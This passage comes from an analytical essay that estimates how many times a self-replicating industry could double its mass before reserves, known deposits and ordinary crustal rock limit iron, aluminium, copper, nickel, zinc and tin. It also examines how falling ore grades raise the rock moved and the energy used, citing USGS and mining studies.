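where $O_n$ is the element's share of the product, $I_n$ its share of the soil, and $E_n$ the fraction that the chemistry recovers, which the team took to be 0.93. Lunar lowland soil is 13.2% iron, so a product that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. The same soil has 14.4 parts per million of copper. A product with just 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms.

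If the plant extracts the elements one after another from the same soil, the scarcest one determines how much soil it must process. A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry uses would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The figure falls to 1,631 kilograms with a list of 28 elements, and to 45 with the 18 that the team selected for its own design.

*LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, the study's chemistry appendix (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility), explains how the designers settled on 18 elements. Extracting all 84 would stretch the copying time to between 100 and 1,000 years. So they listed what the machines needed, added the chemicals required to make those things, then the chemicals required to make those chemicals, and so on until the list stopped growing. The list includes iron, aluminium, silicon, titanium and magnesium, but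 not copper, nickel or zinc, and the wiring is aluminium. Magnets pick out the small amount of free iron in the soil, and hydrofluoric acid breaks down most of the rest. Heating the soil releases carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen.

The designers made a plausible case that the system could supply all the chemical elements it needs, but they acknowledge gaps in the appendix. They couldn't specify how to get boron, which the electronics need, without better knowledge of where it occurs on the Moon. They also didn't add up every element in every machine, which a rigorous demonstration would require.

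### Closure by mass and by part

All three lists of elements exceed 90% closure by mass at extraction ratios between 2 and 14. Supplying the last tenth takes ten to a thousand times as much soil. NASA's team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and bring the remaining vitamin parts from Earth. The mass table lists a 3-tonne electronics plant in brackets and excludes it from the total.

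A high figure for closure by mass can be very misleading. Suppose a machine is 1% copper, and the factory that builds it processes only 10 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. If everything else is available, closure by mass is 99%. But the factory has little more than a hundredth of the copper it needs, and the machine won't run without its copper windings. The figures of 90 to 96% from earlier studies of space manufacturing deserve extra caution, because those studies looked at factories that weren't meant to copy themselves.

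Closure by part is a harder test. The team asked how many new kinds of part a factory needs, on average, to make each kind it already has. If the average is one or more, the list never ends. If it is a half, a factory with 1,000 kinds of part needs 500 more to make them, then 250 to make those, and the total settles at 2,000. The world's industry is proof that the list can end, but the team couldn't say how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

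A factory on the Moon can reasonably import a few tonnes to keep its design simple, but an industry on Earth that keeps doubling would have to double its imports too. If a 14 Gt industry brought in 5% of its mass from outside, its next doubling would need 0.7 Gt of chips, bearings, magnets and instruments, more than half the weight of iron that the world's blast furnaces make in a year. The doubling after that would need 1.4 Gt. The plants that make these parts would have to grow as fast as the industry they supply, so they belong in the mass that has to double.

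## Counting the doublings that the crust allows

The formula for doublings needs a limit, and most metals have several possible ones. The limit could be today's reserves, all the deposits that geologists know of or expect to find, or the metal in ordinary rock. For copper, these limits allow about one, three and fifteen doublings, respectively. Gravel is simpler, because almost any rock can be used.

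### Rock of any kind

Concrete and loose gravel make up four-fifths of human-made mass, so plain rock is the natural place to start. Land covers about 149 million square kilometres, and a cubic metre of rock weighs about 2.7 tonnes. The top 100 metres therefore weigh

$$1.49 \times 10^{14}\ \text{m}^2 \times 100\ \text{m} \times 2.7\ \text{t/m}^3 \approx 4 \times 10^{16}\ \text{t},$$

or 40,000 Tt. That is about 29,000 times today's 1.4 Tt, and $\log_2 29{,}000 \approx 14.8$.

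| Rock available | Mass (Tt) | Doublings of 1.4 Tt | Years if the stock doubles every twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land to a depth of 100 m | 40,000 | 14.8 | 296 |
| Land to a depth of 1 km | 400,000 | 18.1 | 362 |
| The whole continental crust | 22,000,000 | 23.9 | 478 |

For an industry that doubles every year, the number of years equals the number of doublings. Starting from the 1.1 Tt of human-made mass in 2020 would add about a third of a doubling to each row.

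Nobody will dig up the whole continental crust, which is about 40 kilometres thick. The last row is useful mainly for showing how little extra depth helps, since going from 1 kilometre to the bottom of the crust adds fewer than six doublings.

Today's human-made mass would form a layer 3.5 millimetres thick if it were solid rock spread evenly over all land. Ten doublings would make the layer about 3.6 metres thick, which is less than 4% of the rock in the top 100 metres. At the fast pace, builders would add half of the 3.6 metres in the tenth year.

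These figures assume that builders can use any rock, anywhere. If they could use only a tenth of the land, they would lose 3.3 doublings. The cement in concrete needs calcium. Today's mix of materials is roughly 3% calcium by mass, and the crust is about 4%, so calcium would not run out much before the rock does. Much of the crust's calcium is in rocks other than limestone, though, and making cement from those would take more work.

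### Iron and aluminium

About 40 Gt of iron and steel is in use, if the 35 Gt in the material accounts has grown in step with everything else. Tuck (2026), in *Iron Ore*, a chapter of the USGS's annual *Mineral Commodity Summaries*, puts the iron in reserves at 87 Gt and the iron in all resources at more than 260 Gt. The limit $L$ includes the metal already in use, so reserves allow

$$n = \log_2\left(\frac{40 + 87}{40}\right) \approx 1.7$$

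doublings, and resources allow at least 2.9.

That is surprisingly few for a metal that makes up about 5% of the crust. Probably nobody has had much reason to look for more. At the 2025 mining rate of 1.6 Gt of iron a year, reserves alone would last 54 years, and few companies pay to explore for ore they won't sell for half a century. Ordinary rock in the top kilometre of land contains about 20 million Gt of iron, enough for 19 doublings.

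On Tuck's figures, the iron ore in reserves averages 43% iron, about nine times the crustal average. Copper ore at today's typical grade of about 0.5% has some 80 times the crustal average, so moving to poorer rock is a much bigger step for copper than for iron.

Aluminium makes up about 8% of the crust, but nearly all of the metal comes from one ore, bauxite. *Bauxite and Alumina* (Merrill, 2026) estimates bauxite reserves at 29 Gt and resources at 55 to 75 Gt. Generally, 4 tonnes of dried bauxite yield 1 tonne of aluminium, so the reserves hold about 7 Gt of the metal and the resources 14 to 19 Gt.

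The number of doublings also depends on how much aluminium is already in use. This is roughly 1.2 Gt, or sixteen years of output at the 74 million tonnes that smelters made in 2025 (USGS 2026). With that much in use, reserves allow 2.8 doublings and resources allow 3.6 to 4.1.

The four-to-one rule may understate how much bauxite is needed to make aluminium. The world mined about 440 million tonnes of bauxite in 2025, nearly 6 tonnes for each tonne of aluminium it smelted. Some of the ore went into other products or stockpiles, but if each tonne of aluminium does require 6 tonnes of bauxite, reserves allow only 2.3 doublings.

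This matters less than it would for other metals, because bauxite is the cheapest source of aluminium but not the only one. Merrill describes the aluminium in other materials as "essentially inexhaustible" in most of the major producing countries, though companies can't yet extract it at a profit. Clay is one technically feasible source. All the aluminium in the top kilometre of land would allow about 25 doublings, more than any other material here.

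### Copper: which resource figure?

Mines produced about 600 million tonnes (Mt) of copper between 1879 and 2012, according to the USGS's *Assessment of undiscovered copper resources of the world, 2015*. At 20 to 23 Mt a year since then, the total is now about 870 Mt. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, puts reserves at 980 Mt. If all the copper ever mined were still in use, reserves would allow

$$n = \log_2\left(\frac{870 + 980}{870}\right) \approx 1.1$$

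doublings.

Published figures for copper resources range from 1.5 to 6.3 Gt. Most come from the same USGS assessment, which found 2.1 Gt in identified deposits and estimated that another 3.5 Gt remained undiscovered. The International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body, repeats those two numbers in *Long Term Availability of Copper*.

The disagreement is about copper already mined. Flanagan explains that the 2.1 Gt includes about 600 Mt of past production, so only 1.5 Gt of identified copper was still in the ground in 2015. Adding the undiscovered 3.5 Gt gives 5 Gt, the figure the International Copper Association (2018), an industry body, uses for resources. The American Geosciences Institute treats the whole 2.1 Gt as unmined and adds 700 Mt of past production, which counts the mined copper twice and gives a total of 6.3 Gt, including undiscovered copper.

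The limit in the formula should be everything people have mined or could mine, which is 2.1 + 3.5 = 5.6 Gt. That allows $\log_2(5.6/0.87) \approx 2.7$ doublings, which would take 54 years at the slow pace and less than three years at the fast one. The double counting would have added only 0.2 of a doubling.

### How firm is the copper estimate?

The 3.5 Gt of undiscovered copper is a forecast. Geologists mapped 225 areas where the rocks could contain copper deposits, according to the USGS's *Estimate of Undiscovered Copper Resources of the World, 2013* (2014), an earlier summary of the same work. They estimated how many undiscovered deposits each area might contain and assumed that these would resemble known deposits in size and grade. A Monte Carlo simulation then used these estimates to produce a range of possible totals.

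The range of estimates is wide where geologists have explored little. In northeast Asia, they give a 90% chance of at least 76 Mt of undiscovered copper and a 10% chance of at least 500 Mt. For better-explored South America, they give a 90% chance of at least 500 Mt and a 10% chance of at least 1,000 Mt. Copper has 2.1 doublings left if the true world total of undiscovered copper is half the estimated 3.5 Gt, and 3.4 if it is double.

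The assessment is also limited to two types of deposit, which provide about 80% of the world's copper, and to depths of 1 kilometre for one type and 2.5 kilometres for the other. If the remaining types hold a proportionate share, the limit rises from 5.6 to 7 Gt, which allows 3.0 doublings.

Some mined copper is in landfills or too scattered to collect. If a third of all mined copper is no longer in use, the stock that has to double is only 580 Mt. Reserves then allow 1.4 doublings and resources 3.2. This adjustment changes the count about as much as the missing deposit types do.

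### Deeper copper

To estimate how much copper lies in deposits too deep for ordinary surveys, the geologists Kesler and Wilkinson simulated deposits forming and moving through the crust over geological time (*Quantifying Earth's copper*, 2008). By their estimate, the Earth must have formed more than 125,000 deposits to produce the 574 known at or near the surface today. Erosion has destroyed over two-thirds of them, and most of the rest are still buried.

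The University of Michigan's *Nonrenewable copper resources growing scarce* reports that the model's copper estimate for the top kilometre of the United States agreed with the one USGS geologists had built up over hundreds of person-years. This comparison covers only shallow rock, so the deeper estimates rest on the model alone.

Kesler and Wilkinson took 3.3 kilometres as the likely depth limit of future mining and calculated that the copper deposits above it would last 5,500 years. At the mining rate of the time, roughly 15 Mt a year, that is about 85 Gt, or 6.6 doublings. The International Copper Association cites Kesler for a "resource base" of 300 Gt, which would allow 8.4 doublings. The two figures are compatible if the larger one also includes deposits below 3.3 kilometres.

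The top kilometre of land holds about 25,000 Gt of copper, 5,000 times the 5 Gt of resources, based on the crustal average of 63 parts per million in the USGS's *Tin Statistics and Information*. Using this ordinary rock would raise the count to 14.8 doublings, or 13.7 with the lower figure of about 28 parts per million that geochemists give for the upper crust. But most of this copper doesn't form mineral grains of its own, so miners would have to break down the whole rock chemically to get it.

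### Nickel, zinc and tin

Agencies publish reserves for these three metals more readily than the amounts in use, so the table uses round estimates of everything mined so far. These estimates could be wrong by about a third, which would change most of the counts by less than half a doubling.

| Metal | Mined so far (Mt) | Mined in 2025 (Mt) | Reserves (Mt) | Resources (Mt) | Doublings from reserves | Doublings from resources |
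|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 870 | 23 | 980 | 5,000 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Nickel | 80 | 3.9 | over 140 | over 350 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Zinc | 600 | 13 | 240 | 1,900 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Tin | 25 | 0.29 | over 6 | no estimate | 0.3 | – |

The seabed holds about 4.5 Gt of nickel, more than ten times the resources on land, according to a 2022 USGS study cited in Stewart's *Nickel* (2026). If miners could recover it all, nickel would have six doublings left instead of 2.4. Nickel supply has exceeded demand since 2022, and Australia's output fell by more than half in 2025 because low prices led companies to suspend several mines.

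Tolcin (2026), in *Zinc*, reports identified resources of 1.9 Gt but doesn't estimate undiscovered deposits, so the true number of doublings for zinc is probably higher. Much of the zinc mined so far has also been lost, because it is used in coatings that corrode in place of the steel beneath them. If only half of the mined zinc is still in use, reserves allow 0.8 of a doubling and identified resources allow 2.9.

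Tin looks the scarcest, with reserves for only a third of a doubling, or four months of growth at the fast pace. This figure is low partly because little of the world's tin has been counted. Friedline (2026), in *Tin*, describes the world's resources as extensive but gives no number.

### Why reserves are a poor ceiling

Copper reserves have more than tripled since 1970 despite decades of mining. They stood at 790 Mt in 2018, according to the International Copper Association, and have since risen to 980 Mt, even though mines produced roughly 170 Mt over the same period.

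Jowitt, Mudd and Thompson (2020) attribute this to companies mapping more of the orebodies they already know about. They expect social and environmental conflicts and poor government management of mining to threaten supply over the coming decades more than running out of reserves will. *Global Resource Assessments of Primary Metals* uses national and global data on many metals and similarly finds that known resources have grown along with total production.

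Reserve figures can also change sharply for reasons unrelated to mining or drilling. The world's tin reserves rose from over 4.2 Mt in the USGS (2025) summary to over 6 Mt a year later. Most of the increase came from Indonesia, which had no figure in the earlier table and 1.4 Mt in the new one. In May 2026 the USGS cut its figure for Brazil's rare-earth reserves from 21 Mt to 11 Mt (*Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*, 2026).

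Reserve figures also depend on definitions. Australia reports a broader category than most mining companies do. Under the industry's own reporting code, its iron reserves would be 10 Gt instead of 27 Gt, which alone would cut the world total by a fifth. The USGS doesn't measure reserves itself, and compilers have carried some national figures forward for years without new information.

Past growth in reserves doesn't mean they can keep growing forever. When companies confirm a new orebody, they reclassify its metal from resource to reserve, but the amount in the ground stays the same. Past reserve growth also kept pace with demand that took decades to double. An industry that doubled every year would need to find and confirm as much copper in its first year as people have mined in all of history, and nobody knows whether exploration could go that fast.

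### Why "years of supply" misleads

Dividing reserves by annual production gives the static reserve life, the number of years that reserves would last if use never changed. For copper, 980 million tonnes divided by 23 million tonnes a year is about 43 years. This figure mostly reflects how far ahead companies find it worthwhile to drill, though people often read it as a countdown. According to International Copper Association data, copper's static life moved between about 26 and 61 years from 1950 to 2017, with no sign of reaching zero.

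It also breaks down when use grows. If annual use starts at $U$ and grows at a steady rate $g$, an amount $R$ in the ground lasts

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gR}{U}\right)$$

years. With $g = \ln 2 / 20$, which doubles use every twenty years, copper reserves last 26 years instead of 43.

| Copper supply | Years at constant use | Years if use doubles every twenty years | Years if use doubles every year |
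|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves, 980 Mt | 43 | 26 | 5 |
| Undiscovered resources, 3,500 Mt | 152 | 53 | 7 |
| Deposits above 3.3 km | 5,500 | 152 | 12 |

As the USGS announced, its estimate of undiscovered copper is enough to meet current demand for more than 150 years, but the same copper would last only about 50 years if demand grew at the slow-case rate. Kesler and Wilkinson's figure of 5,500 years falls to about 150 years in the slow case and 12 in the fast one.

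Even the last column is too generous for a self-replicating industry, because it starts from today's mining rate of 23 Mt a year. Doubling all the copper in use within a year would take 870 Mt, about 38 times that amount, and would use up nearly all the reserves. Counting doublings of the copper in use avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the mining rate.

### Metal that people can use again

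The number of doublings left depends on the ratio of all the metal, in use and in the ground, to the metal in use. For copper, with 870 Mt in use and 980 Mt in the ground, this gives $\log_2((870 + 980)/870)$, or about 1.1 doublings. Leaving the 870 Mt out of the numerator gives less than 0.2, which is too low because that copper is still there after the next 980 Mt is mined.

Keeping old copper in use requires recycling, but recycling statistics overstate how much old copper is recovered. Flanagan reports that scrap contributed about 30% of the US copper supply in 2025, but 760,000 tonnes of that scrap were offcuts from factories that had only just bought the copper. Worn-out products provided 160,000 tonnes, about 7% of US consumption. This share is small partly because copper stays in buildings for decades, and the buildings demolished today date from a time when the world used much less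 of it.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that nobody recycled copper. At the slow pace, with copper products lasting thirty years, mines would have to produce 55% more copper than the stock gained, to replace what people threw away, and the 2.7 doublings would fall to about 2.2. At the fast pace, with products lasting five years, mines would have to produce only about 3% more than the stock gained, as they do for short-lived machines. Recycling would therefore add about half a doubling for a slowly growing economy and almost nothing for one that doubles every year.

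### Starting from machines instead of everything

An industry that copies only its machines starts with less metal, so it can double more times. If the 14 Gt of productive equipment is nearly all iron and steel, and iron already in other uses stays there, known iron resources allow 4.3 doublings of the equipment instead of 2.9.

In Flanagan's breakdown of American copper use, buildings take 42%, electrical and electronic products 23% and industrial machinery 7%. If the world's copper is distributed in the same way, machinery and electrical products contain about 260 Mt, and copper resources also allow roughly 4.3 doublings from there. An automated economy would probably use more copper per tonne of machinery than today's, which would reduce the number of doublings.

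So starting smaller adds roughly a year and a half at the fast pace. Known deposits of iron and copper would still run out within about five years, unless the industry moved to poorer rock or other metals.

### Doublings by material

The table counts doublings of the amount of each material now in use, except for copper, nickel, zinc and tin, where it uses the amount mined so far. The last column assumes that miners could recover every atom in the top kilometre of land, and that concentrations there match the average for the whole crust, which is about 80 parts per million for nickel.

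| Material | Amount in use or mined (Gt) | Doublings from reserves | Doublings from known and expected deposits | Doublings from all rock to 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock of any kind | 1,400 | – | – | 18 |
| Iron | 40 | 1.7 | over 2.9 | 19 |
| Aluminium | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.6–4.1 (bauxite only) | 25 |
| Copper | 0.87 | 1.1 | 2.7 (6.6 with deposits to 3.3 km) | 15 |
| Nickel | 0.08 | over 1.5 | over 2.4 (6 with the seabed) | 19 |
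| Zinc | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 (identified only) | 16 |
| Tin | 0.025 | over 0.3 | no estimate | 15 |

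## What poorer ore costs in rock, machines and energy

Known and expected copper deposits allow fewer than three doublings, while ordinary rock allows about fifteen. To reach fifteen, miners would have to work ever poorer ore. The ore grade, or the share of metal in the mined rock, determines how much rock they must move for each tonne of metal, and most of the machinery and energy needed depends on that amount.

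### Rock per tonne of copper

Mills lose some of the metal, so the calculation needs both the grade $g$ and the recovery $r$, the fraction of the metal that the mill keeps. The ore needed for one tonne of metal is

$$\frac{1}{g \times r}\ \text{tonnes}.$$

American copper ore averaged about 2% copper early in the twentieth century, and world ore now averages a little over 0.5%. Ordinary mills can't process ore much below 0.2%. At 85% recovery, producing a tonne of copper takes 59 tonnes of ore at 2%, 235 tonnes at 0.5% and 588 tonnes at 0.2%. Open-pit miners also have to remove the overburden. If they remove two tonnes of it for each tonne of ore, a plausible round figure, the total rock moved per tonne of copper rises to 176, 706 and 1,765 tonnes.

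Mining poorer ore takes more machines because there is more rock to handle. A mine that makes 100,000 tonnes of copper a year from 0.5% ore would fill a 300-tonne truck about 650 times a day. With 0.2% ore, it would need about 1,600 truckloads a day, and its crushers, mills and waste dumps would have to handle two and a half times as much material. The increase is probably larger, because mines tend to recover a smaller share of the copper from poorer ore.

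Doubling the copper now in use, about 870 Mt, would take roughly 200 Gt of ore containing 0.5% copper, or 600 Gt of rock including overburden. That is more than twice as much earth as people now move in a year for all purposes.

### Where the energy goes

As ore gets poorer, the energy used per tonne of copper rises more slowly than the amount of rock, because only some of the steps handle rock. Miners dig and haul the ore, then machines crush it and grind it to powder. In flotation, the mill stirs the powder into water with chemicals and air bubbles, and the copper minerals stick to the bubbles and rise. This produces a concentrate of about 30% copper, whatever the grade of the ore. Smelting and refining start from this concentrate, so they use the same energy per tonne of copper for rich ore as for poor.

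*The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs* (Koppelaar and Koppelaar, 2016) reprints an earlier researcher's figures for each step, derived from eight Freeport-McMoRan mines. The totals below use the middle of the range for grinding.

| Step (MJ per kilogram of copper) | 1% ore | 0.5% ore | 0.25% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 6.3 | 13.7 | 27.4 |
| Crushing | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
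| Grinding | 6.4–10.6 | 11.9–21.1 | 23.9–42.2 |
| Flotation, regrinding, waste disposal | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Smelting and refining | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Total | 35 | 53 | 89 |

The rock-handling steps double almost exactly each time the grade halves, which suggests that someone scaled these numbers from typical operations and did not measure them separately at each grade. They fit a simple rule, with the grade $g$ in percent and the energy in megajoules (MJ) per kilogram:

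$$E \approx 17 + \frac{18}{g}$$

The rule gives 26 MJ at 2%, 53 MJ at 0.5% and 107 MJ at 0.2%. Ore at 0.2% takes ten times as much rock as ore at 2%, but only about four times the energy. The fixed 17 MJ becomes a smaller share of the total as the grade falls, and at 0.2% the rock accounts for more than four-fifths of the energy.

Ore with smaller copper grains also takes more energy to process, because the mill has to grind it finer, which wears out more steel and uses more power. Norgate and Jahanshahi estimate that producing a kilogram of copper from 0.5% ore takes 131 MJ when the mill grinds to 75 thousandths of a millimetre, including the energy used to make the steel and chemicals. Grinding to 5 thousandths raises that to 244 MJ, about the same increase as halving the grade would cause.

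### Measurements across metals and mines

Fizaine and Court (2015), in *Renewable electricity producing technologies and metal depletion*, compared 34 metals, from iron to gold, and found that the energy needed per tonne varied as the ore grade to the power −0.60. A metal with ore half as rich therefore took about 52% more energy per tonne (95% confidence interval 34% to 72%). Grade explained 59% of the variation.

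This evidence compares different metals, so it doesn't directly show what happens to one metal as its ore gets poorer. Metals also differ in chemistry, and aluminium takes a great deal of energy even though its ore is rich. For copper ore at 0.5%, the fitted line gives about 420 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne of copper, while a table in the same paper lists 33 to 64. For copper alone, Fizaine and Court plot the results of Norgate and Jahanshahi, which give a steeper exponent of −0.86, or 81% more energy for each halving of ore grade.

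Koppelaar and Koppelaar collected 191 yearly records from 28 copper mining operations in nine countries, mostly from company sustainability reports for 2003 to 2015. They subtracted the energy used for smelting and for by-products such as gold, and estimated the depth of each mine from company documents and satellite maps. They dropped one Zambian operation because it pumps around 400 tonnes of water for every tonne of copper.

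Koppelaar and Koppelaar found that energy use rose steeply as the grade fell at mines that mill their ore. At a depth of 300 metres, their equation for surface mines gives 52 MJ per kilogram of copper at a grade of 0.5%, 95 MJ at 0.4% and 255 MJ at 0.3%. Underground mines reach 447 MJ at 0.3%. They describe 0.5% as something like a biophysical barrier for present technology. They found no effect of grade on energy use at mines that leach their ore by trickling acid through heaps of it to dissolve the copper.

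The steep rise below 0.5% deserves little weight. The lowest-grade mines that Koppelaar and Koppelaar single out worked ore close to 0.5%, so the figures for 0.4% and 0.3% depend heavily on the form of the equation. In that equation, the logarithm of energy rises in proportion to one over the grade. At 0.2% it would give about 1,850 MJ for mining and milling, compared with 90 MJ from the step-by-step rule.

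It also conflicts with evidence from actual mines. The International Copper Association reports that the Highland Valley mine in Canada processed 0.47% ore in 1988 and 0.30% ore in 2012. If producing a kilogram of copper there had taken 255 MJ of electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, the power would have cost about $5, more than half the copper's selling price.

Some of the apparent effect of ore grade on energy use is due to depth. Three of the mines in the sample had ore grades near 0.5%. The one that was 150 metres deep used 47 MJ per kilogram, and the two that were 900 and 1,200 metres deep used 81 and 93 MJ per kilogram.

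*Decreasing Ore Grades in Global Metallic Mining* (Calvo, Mudd and colleagues, 2016) uses company data from 38 mines around the world, 14 of them copper mines in Chile, the largest copper producer. The grade of Chilean ore fell by about 25% in ten years, while the mines' energy use rose by 46%. Production also rose by about 30%, so energy use per tonne of copper rose only about 12%. The amount of ore per tonne of copper must have risen more, by about a third, so the mines probably became more efficient or shifted towards processes that use less energy. Electricity use among the Chilean mines varied from 12 to 46 kilowatt-hours per tonne of ore, and some of the lowest figures came from mines that extract copper by leaching.

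Chile used 1.4% more energy to mine copper in 2016 than in 2015 but produced over 220,000 tonnes less, according to *Informe consumo de energía de la minería del cobre al año 2016*, a report by Cochilco, the state copper commission. Energy use per tonne therefore rose by about 5%. The commission attributes the rise to ageing mines, falling ore grades and a shift from leaching to concentrates, but doesn't separate their effects.

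Technology has sometimes more than made up for poorer ore. Over the twentieth century the average grade of American copper ore fell from 2% to 0.8%, yet the inflation-adjusted price of copper fell from about $8,000 a tonne in 1900 to $2,350 in 1999. Flotation, larger mines and leaching helped lower the price. Prices then roughly quadrupled by 2011, so technology may not keep making up for falling grades.

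The exponent for mining and milling therefore seems to be close to −1 at a given level of technology, so halving the grade doubles the energy. For the whole chain up to refined metal, the exponent is closer to zero, probably between −0.6 and −0.9 at today's grades.

### How fast grades fall

The consultancy AME, which keeps a database of the world's mines, finds that the average copper content of mined ore fell from 0.75% in 2005 to 0.56% in 2023. It fell from 1.39% to 0.96% in underground ore and from 0.78% to 0.52% in the main type of open-pit ore. AME attributes the decline to poorer ore at some of the largest old mines and to new mines that started with low grades. It expects the average to stay near 0.56% for the next five years.

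The average grade of mined ore can fall even while rich ore remains, since a cheaper process or a higher price also makes poor ore worth mining. To estimate what remains, geologists rank known ore from richest to poorest and add up the copper. The resulting grade-tonnage curve shows the grade miners will have reached after extracting any given amount. Gerst (2008) drew such curves for 1.78 Gt of mineable copper in four types of deposit. Northey, Mohr and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling future copper ore grade decline*, combined a database of deposits with a model of supply and demand, and found that the average grade of the world's copper resources was about 0.49%. Mined ore is now close to that average, so miners can no longer keep the overall grade up by choosing the best deposits first.

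Curves of this kind become unreliable outside the range of the data. Under a well-known rule by the geologist Lasky, the average grade drops by a fixed amount each time the tonnage of ore multiplies by a fixed factor. If the rule is carried far enough, the next block of ore would need a negative grade to bring the average down by the required amount. DeYoung (1981), in *The Lasky cumulative tonnage-grade relationship*, warns that the formula predicts physically impossible situations below some limiting grade. Projecting the historical decline in grades is no more reliable. *Can ultimate recoverable resources (URRs) be assessed* (2023) finds that a curve can fit copper's past grades closely (R² = 0.97) and still imply an implausibly small total for all the copper people will ever mine.

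### Copper at two, five and ten times today's economy

Binder used the grade-tonnage curve to estimate how much more mining equipment a bigger economy would need for each tonne of copper. Binder assumed nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use and that the equipment needed per tonne of copper rises in proportion to the tonnage of ore. The last column applies the step-by-step energy rule to Binder's grades.

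| Size of the economy | Poorest copper ore in use | Mining capital per tonne of copper | Energy per kilogram of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 | 53 MJ |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.35 | 66 MJ |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 | 89 MJ |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 | 137 MJ |

Binder says that smooth extrapolation probably breaks down at ten times the copper mined so far, where the ore grade is below what ordinary mills can handle and close to the grade below which copper stops forming its own minerals. Deposit estimates support this, since ten times is more than 8 Gt and the known and expected deposits, including copper already mined, hold 5.6 Gt. Even the figure for five times is extrapolated well beyond the 1.78 Gt that Gerst plotted.

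Up to about five times, the estimates are more likely too high than too low. They compare the poorest ore a future economy would use with today's average ore, but most of that economy's copper would still come from better ore. They also leave out any improvement in technology. On the other hand, they don't allow for lower recovery or extra overburden.

Binder estimates that the capital needed per tonne of nickel would rise to 1.5 times today's level in an economy twice the size and 2.5 times in one five times the size. In an economy ten times the size, nodules from the deep seabed might keep it below four times. Nickel has little rich ore to use first, with only 1.7% of known resources in the best tenth by grade, compared with 15 to 20% for iron and zinc. Iron would need at most 1.4 times the capital even in an economy ten times the size, because the poorest iron ore in use is still about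 half as rich as the best. The cost of lithium would hardly change in an economy up to five times the size. Binder finds that these increases would slow a fast-growing economy only slightly, since mining uses a small part of its capital.

Some elements can be mined only along with others. Dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions. To get enough of it, miners would have to process 50 to 100 times its mass in rare earths that few people want. Cobalt similarly depends on copper and nickel mining, so its output can't grow much unless copper and nickel output does too.

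### The mineralogical barrier

In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur in two kinds of rock. In ordinary rock, copper atoms are scattered through common silicate minerals, where they replace iron or magnesium atoms. These minerals can hold only a little copper. Where hot fluids have concentrated much more of it, the copper forms separate grains, usually combined with sulphur. Skinner thought that such concentration is rare but strong where it happens, so very little rock has an intermediate copper content. A graph of the world's copper by grade would then have two humps, a huge one near the crustal average and a tiny one for ore.

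The mineralogical barrier is the grade below which a metal no longer forms its own grains, probably around 0.1% for copper. Above it, a mill only has to crush the rock and pick out the copper-rich pieces. Below it, no piece is richer in copper than its neighbours, so a plant has to break down the minerals themselves.

Binder estimates that crossing the barrier multiplies the energy needed by 100 to 1,000. Auping's *Modelling the Skinner Thesis* (2014) gives Skinner's own estimate as about ten times the energy at the same grade. Both can be right, because a miner who crosses the barrier also moves from rock with 0.1% copper to rock with perhaps a sixteenth to a thirty-sixth as much. To get the same amount of copper, the miner must process 16 to 36 times as much rock at ten times the energy per tonne, which takes 160 to 360 times the energy.

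Skinner applied the argument to copper, nickel, cobalt, zinc, tin, lead, gold, silver and the platinum metals. Iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium, titanium and manganese have no barrier, because they are common enough to form their own minerals or be main ingredients of ordinary ones. They become gradually harder to extract as the ore gets poorer.

Few people doubt the chemistry, but Skinner's two humps remain unproven. Gerst found that copper in known deposits follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve when the grades are on a logarithmic scale. Auping reports that Gerst couldn't tell whether this was the whole distribution or just the smaller of the two humps. *A lognormal distribution of metal resources* (USGS, 2011) tested 1,984 well-explored deposits. Together they fitted a lognormal distribution poorly, but within 19 separate deposit types the fit failed in only 8 of 73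 tests. These data describe ore well but don't cover rock with 0.03% copper, which mining companies have little reason to drill.

Whether the humps exist also matters less than people tend to assume. *Modelling the Skinner Thesis* simulates copper mining under both distributions and finds that grades fall more slowly with two humps than with one. This is probably because a two-humped distribution has more of the remaining minable copper near today's grades. Mining would then be easier for a few decades and much harder afterwards. An industry that doubles every year would use up the easier copper in three or four years.

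### Mining ordinary rock for everything at once

The chemist Ugo Bardi describes a "universal mining machine" that would work beyond the barrier by melting any rock, breaking it into atoms and sorting the elements. A blog post, *Bardi's Universal Mining Machine* (2017), repeats his calculation and tries to rescue the idea. Breaking all the chemical bonds in a kilogram of rock takes about 10 MJ. Bardi assumed that the upper crust contains 25 parts per million of copper, so extracting a kilogram of copper would take 40 tonnes of rock and 400 GJ. That is about 7,500 times the 53 MJ needed to extract it from 0.5% ore.

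At that rate, extracting the 15 Mt of copper that mines were producing each year would have taken 6,000 exajoules. That is about 11.5 times the world's primary energy for 2012, using Fizaine and Court's figure, rather than the 20 times Bardi gave. Even the lower figure is too high for this method to replace copper mines today.

The blog's author, Tom S., points out that the same 400 GJ also yields 40 tonnes of other elements. If people used them all, the energy would be 10 MJ per kilogram of material, less than the roughly 15 MJ needed to make a kilogram of glass, and the copper would take no extra energy.

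Demand for the elements would have to match their proportions in the rock. Tom S. estimates that almost 80% of the output would be fit only for glass, and the world makes about 70 Mt of glass a year. If these machines supplied all of that glass, they would also produce about 4,900 tonnes of copper, 6,300 of nickel, 1,800 of lithium and 20,000 of rare earths a year. That is about 5% of the rare earths that mines now produce but only 0.02% of the copper.

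Builders use far more gravel and concrete than glass, so suppose the machines also supplied the roughly 37 Gt that the world adds to its buildings and other objects each year. They would yield about 2.3 Mt of copper, a tenth of today's output, and use more than half of the world's energy. A quarry can crush the same stone with perhaps a hundredth of the energy. One of the blog's commenters rightly asks why anyone would get silicon by taking rock apart when they could dig up sand. A by-product saves only the energy that people would otherwise have spent to get it, which is close to nothing for most of the crust.

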